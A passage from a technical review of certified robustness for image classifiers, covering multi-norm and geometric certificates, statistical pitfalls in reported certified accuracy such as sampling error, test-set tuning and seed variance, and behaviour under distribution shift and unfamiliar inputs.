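Training for one norm gave few certificates in the others, particularly on CIFAR-10. Training for two norms together raised the share of inputs certified in all three from 3.5% to 26.3%. Compared with training for ℓ∞ alone, it lowered clean accuracy and ℓ∞ certified accuracy by about two percentage points each.

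These percentages are lower bounds on robust accuracy, and attacks on other networks suggest that the low ones partly reflect the verifier's limits. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, adversarially trained a larger CIFAR-10 network for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The network kept 59% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. A similar network trained for ℓ2 kept 29% under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, but robustness seems to carry over between norms better than certificates do.

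### Rotations, warps and patches

Moving the contents of an image can change its pixel values greatly, as happened when the 3 in the previous section was shifted sideways by one pixel. An ℓp certificate therefore guarantees almost nothing about shifts, rotations or stretching.

Dai and colleagues tested their networks against 12 kinds of attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for eight of them.

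| Attack | Trained for ℓ∞, 8/255 | Trained for ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| Colour shifts | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 51.0% | 45.1% |
| Artificial snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| Kaleidoscope patterns | 39.4% | 30.1% |
| Coarser pixels | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| Small spatial warps | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Worst of all 12 for each image | 1.3% | 0.1% |

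A successful attack proves that the network is fragile, whereas a missing certificate does not. An attacker free to choose among these 12 kinds of change could fool the ℓ∞ network on all but 1.3% of the test images. Some robustness did carry over, since the network kept 56% accuracy under colour shifts even though it was not trained against them. Penalising sensitivity to random noise during training raised its accuracy under spatial warps from 6% to 42% but lowered its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 51% to 41%. These networks were adversarially trained but not certified, so the figures do not measure how certified networks respond to warps.

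Jiang and colleagues computed certificates for geometric changes to CIFAR-10 images. Their ℓ∞-trained network had a certified accuracy of 27.8% for rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, and 33.2% for rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with a shear of up to 2%. Their ℓ2-trained network had 36.6% for the larger rotations but 0.0% for the smaller rotations with shear. A network that withstands every rotation up to 10 degrees also withstands those up to 2, and a 2% shear is tiny, so the zero probably comes from a loose bound rather than a fragile network.

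An attacker might also rewrite a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. The ℓ∞-trained network had certificates against such patches for 68.9% of MNIST images but for no CIFAR-10 images. The multi-norm methods raised the CIFAR-10 figure to at most 16%.

### The case for ℓp certificates

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certification is still worthwhile, mainly because a proof ends the cycle in which one group publishes a defence, another breaks it and a third patches it. Accuracy under attack holds only until someone finds a better attack, whereas certified accuracy from a sound verifier also holds against future attacks, provided they stay within the certified radius of each input and the correct label doesn't change within that radius.

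They extend the argument to classifiers in use. Suppose a system runs a verifier on every image it receives and withholds the label if there is no certificate. If an attacker changed an image by at most ε, any label the system gives is the one the classifier would have given the original image. This is the reasoning about x₀ and x at the start of the section, stated as a theorem. The system doesn't need to detect attacks within the bound, because they can't have changed any label it gives.

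That answers part of the position paper's criticism. A certificate cannot show whether someone altered an image, but this doesn't matter if the attacker stays within the bound. The certificate also limits certificate-guided attacks, which cannot find adversarial examples inside the certified ball. It does not address the results on spoofed and ghost certificates, because those attacks change the image by more than the certified radius. The bound is an assumption about the attacker that the classifier cannot enforce, since someone who can send any image file can change the image by any amount.

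Certifying a classifier against every change that leaves a picture looking the same would require defining those changes precisely enough for a proof, which Mangal and colleagues doubt anyone can do. If the definition relied on a second neural network to compare pictures, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

Researchers can certify further kinds of change one at a time, starting from the methods for ℓp balls. A single number, the angle, describes each rotated version of an image, although these versions do not form a ball. A verifier can take all angles from −10 to 10 degrees, work out the range of values that each pixel can have, and pass those ranges through the network as it would for an ℓ∞ ball. The multi-norm results give some support to the idea that ℓp robustness is a basis for robustness to other changes. On CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy over three sets of geometric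 changes was 28.1% with ℓ∞ training and 34.9% with the best multi-norm method. However, a network trained for geometric changes lacked robustness across the norms. Certifying more kinds of change partly answers the objection that a certificate covers only one norm, but each addition covers only the changes that someone has thought to describe.

Checking every image in use also requires a fast verifier. Mangal and colleagues consider sampling, linear relaxation and constraint solvers too slow for this and favour the much faster Lipschitz test. They concede that an attacker can send images that fail the check, so that the system gives no answer. GhostCert had this effect on ImageNet. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label with an ℓ2 limit of only 2, the single smoothed network at σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of the attacked photographs, all of which it had labelled correctly before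 the attack.

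## Does certified accuracy on the test set hold for other images?

Certified accuracy summarises many separate proofs, each covering the ball around one test image. If a verifier certifies 6,000 of 10,000 images with the right label, none of its 6,000 proofs covers an image outside those balls. The verifier can check a new image when it arrives, but the 60% is only an estimate of how often that check will succeed. The estimate is reliable only if the new images come from the same source as the test set and nobody used the test set to choose the network.

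### Sampling error

Suppose the test images are a random sample of all the images that the classifier might receive. If a share p of n images is certified, the 95% interval for the share among all such images is approximately

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 60%, the interval is ±4.3 percentage points with 500 images and ±1.0 point with 10,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images, so their ImageNet figure of 46% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 could be off by 4.4 points either way.

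Comparisons between networks are more precise if certification tends to fail on the same images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained MNIST networks with six certified-training methods at ε = 0.3. Of the test images, 9,180 were certified for all six networks and 452 for none. If the failures had been independent, only about 6,816 images would have been certified for all six, and practically no image would have failed for all six.

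The six networks therefore differ on only 368 images. Even if two of them disagreed on all 368, the interval for the difference in their certified accuracy would be about ±0.4 points. Their certified accuracies range from 93.64% to 93.95%, a gap of 0.31 points, so the best and worst methods may do equally well on new digits.

### Settings chosen on the test set

The formula applies only if the researchers fixed the network before they saw any test results. Suppose instead that they try 100 settings, each with a true certified accuracy of 60%, and publish the best score on 10,000 images. If the errors were independent, that score would average about 61.2%, but the chosen network would still average 60% on new images. Real networks often fail on the same images, which makes the overestimate smaller.

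This bias helps explain why Kaulen and colleagues got worse CIFAR-10 results at 2/255, and in almost every case at 8/255, when they chose settings on held-out training images. Holding out a fifth of the training images may also have caused part of the drop, since it can leave fewer for training.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect more directly, using 36,000 ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and four other benchmarks. In each run they trained networks with 30 random settings, picked the best network on validation images and the best on test images, then compared the two on the test images. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but often by less than other sources of variation, such as how the data was split. The ranking of the models hardly changed as long as all of them were tuned on the test set.

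This evidence suggests that a ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages behind it. But the experiment measured clean accuracy, and Kaulen's group tried 300 settings per method, ten times as many as the experiment did. The experiment also gave every model the same number of attempts, which certified-training papers have not done.

### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing it produces a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks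 trained to recognise frost in pictures of the Martian surface.

| Dataset | ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

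The clean accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing because the variation between seeds is larger.

That conclusion is too strong for robustly trained classifiers. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and their MNIST radii are less than a tenth of the smaller of the two radii usually used for MNIST. They also chose radii at which certified accuracy falls steeply. Mean certified accuracy drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε, so a standard deviation of 29 points corresponds to a difference in radius of about 0.001, or a quarter of one grey level.

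Certified training gives much more consistent results between runs. Mao and colleagues report a mean certified accuracy of 93.82% on MNIST at 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Kaulen and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and found variation of at most 0.5 points, so they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant. By that standard, AD-CERT's published lead of 0.48 points over CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is insignificant.

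Smoothed classifiers can vary more between training runs. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), the exception to the pattern of small spreads, reports standard deviations in clean accuracy of 0.61, 0.40 and 1.86 points on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, with nine runs at each. At the highest noise level, reducing the standard error of the mean to 0.1 points would take roughly 400 runs.

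Choosing the best seed introduces the same bias as choosing the best settings. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reran interval training on MNIST with ten seeds. Its published figures for two networks, 74% and 86.8%, were each the best of the ten. The researchers had expected this because they had tuned the other settings with the seed that produced those figures.

Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves to test whether a random seed that gives a high score on some images also does so on others. On MNIST, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.966. On the Mars pictures it was as low as 0.311, so the best network on one half was often not the best on the other.

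The Mars result is uncertain. The standard error from fifty images is about seven points, as large as most of the differences between the networks. The correlation of 0.311 is based on ten networks, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Le and Cao's own figures support their advice that researchers report confidence intervals and verify networks on larger and more varied sets of unseen images.

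### Digits with a grey background

Testing more images from the same source reduces sampling error but doesn't show what happens when the source changes. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a small change of this kind by multiplying every pixel value of an MNIST image by one constant and adding another, which lowers the contrast and can turn the black background dark grey. People could still read the digits easily, and the networks still classified them correctly. The group then attacked the altered images with the Carlini–Wagner method.

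The table covers the settings that left white pixels white. One network is Mądry's, trained adversarially, and the other comes from Wong and Kolter's certified training. In the last column, the limit on the attack is reduced in proportion to the contrast.

| Network and ε | Background (0 is black) | Accuracy before attack | Attack succeeds, limit ε | Attack succeeds, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
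| Mądry, 0.3 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Mądry, 0.3 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| Mądry, 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Wong and Kolter, 0.1 | 0 | 97.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Wong and Kolter, 0.1 | 0.05 | 97.5% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Wong and Kolter, 0.1 | 0.1 | 97.4% | 86.4% | 80.7% |

None of this contradicts a certificate. Suppose Wong and Kolter's network has a certificate at 0.1 for a digit on a black background. Raising the background to 0.1 moves the image to the edge of the certified ball, so its label cannot change. The attack then changes the new image by up to 0.1 more, which can take it 0.2 from the original, outside the certified ball. A sound verifier would not certify the new image if an attack on it succeeds, so certified accuracy on the digits with the 0.1 background could be at most about 13%, although the network classifies 97.4% of them correctly.

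Across all the settings, the attack's success rate rises with the brightest grey that the attacker can give a background pixel. On Mądry's network, the rate is 10% when this limit is 0.30, 52% at 0.34, 82% at 0.37 and about 94% at 0.40. Wong and Kolter's network shows the same pattern just above 0.10. Both networks seem to have learned to ignore greys up to the brightest level that an attacker could reach from black during training, much like the thresholding defence. A slightly grey background lets the attacker exceed that level.

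### Distance from the training images

Zhang and colleagues' more general explanation is that robust training protects only images close to the training data. They measured closeness as the average distance from a test image to its five nearest training images, using the features that a network computes. On CIFAR-10 test images with unchanged contrast, attacks at 8/255 succeeded against Mądry's network on 37.9% of the images it had classified correctly, and the success rate rose with distance from the training data. A small CIFAR-10 network with certified training showed the same trend.

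They infer that robust training will struggle on complex images, because no practical training set can cover them all. The correlation fits this view but doesn't establish it, since an unusual picture may be both far from the training data and hard to classify. Distance also doesn't explain the results for the grey digits. Reducing the contrast by 30% hardly changed the distances, but it raised the attack's success rate against Mądry's network from 9.7% to 98.6%.

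*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that some corruptions of CIFAR-10 images reduced the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers by up to 56%. Changes that vary gradually across the image caused the largest drops. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy without an attack on 15 corruptions of MNIST and found that certified training helped with some and hurt with others. Neither certified nor adversarial training worked against changes in brightness, and classifiers with higher certified accuracy were not reliably more accurate on corrupted digits.

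A different kind of certificate covers such shifts. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds a classifier's accuracy on a population of images, rather than guaranteeing that the predicted label of one image won't change. The bound holds for every population within a stated average distance of the original, where distance can measure changes in colour or brightness. The method obtains this bound by randomly varying those properties of each input before classifying it. Users still have to know what kind of shift to expect and how large it could be.

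### Certificates for images of something else

A deployed classifier may also receive images that belong to none of its classes. Any label it gives them is wrong, but a verifier can still prove that the label is stable. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) investigated how often this happens, and whether a certificate is a useful sign that a label is right, in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*.

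For familiar images, labels with a certificate are more likely to be right. In one example with traffic signs, about 90% of images were labeled correctly and 8% incorrectly. Requiring a certificate at a small radius reduced these shares to about 80% and 2%. The error rate among the remaining labels fell from roughly one in twelve to one in forty.

The experiment on unfamiliar images used the radius at which 95% of the familiar test images had certificates, and measured how many unfamiliar images had certificates at that radius.

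| Network | Unfamiliar images | Share certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | Handwritten letters | 48.3% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | Japanese characters | 39.4% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | Clothing | 64.6% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 pictures | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial training | House numbers | 90.5% |
| Traffic signs, trained to recognise outliers | CIFAR-10 pictures | 99.3% |

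For the adversarially trained traffic-sign network, a certificate gives almost no information about whether a picture shows a sign. Suppose the network receives 900 signs and 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. The verifier would certify about 855 of the signs and 95 of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so one in ten certified pictures would have no correct class, the same proportion as before certification.

A larger certified radius can even be misleading. For the network in the last row, a randomly chosen traffic sign had a larger radius than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 picture only 19% of the time.

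Franco and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network's labels become robust far from the training data. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in a region where the network is linear. From there the margin normally grows in proportion to the input, while the effect of a change of size ε stays the same. In the two-pixel network from the earlier verifier comparison, the image (0.6, 0.4) is robust at radii below 0.15, the input (6, 4) below 3.75, and (60, 40) below 39.75. Real pixels can't exceed 1, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the results in the table, but it shows that an input can have a large radius without resembling the training data.

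Franco and colleagues recommend combining certificates with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. On the network trained to recognise outliers, a detector based only on the highest class probability accepted 95% of the signs and 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. On the adversarially trained network, the same detector accepted 96.0% of the pictures, so it was no better than the certificates. Detectors based on distance from the training data might also miss Zhang's low-contrast digits, because the digits' distances hardly changed.
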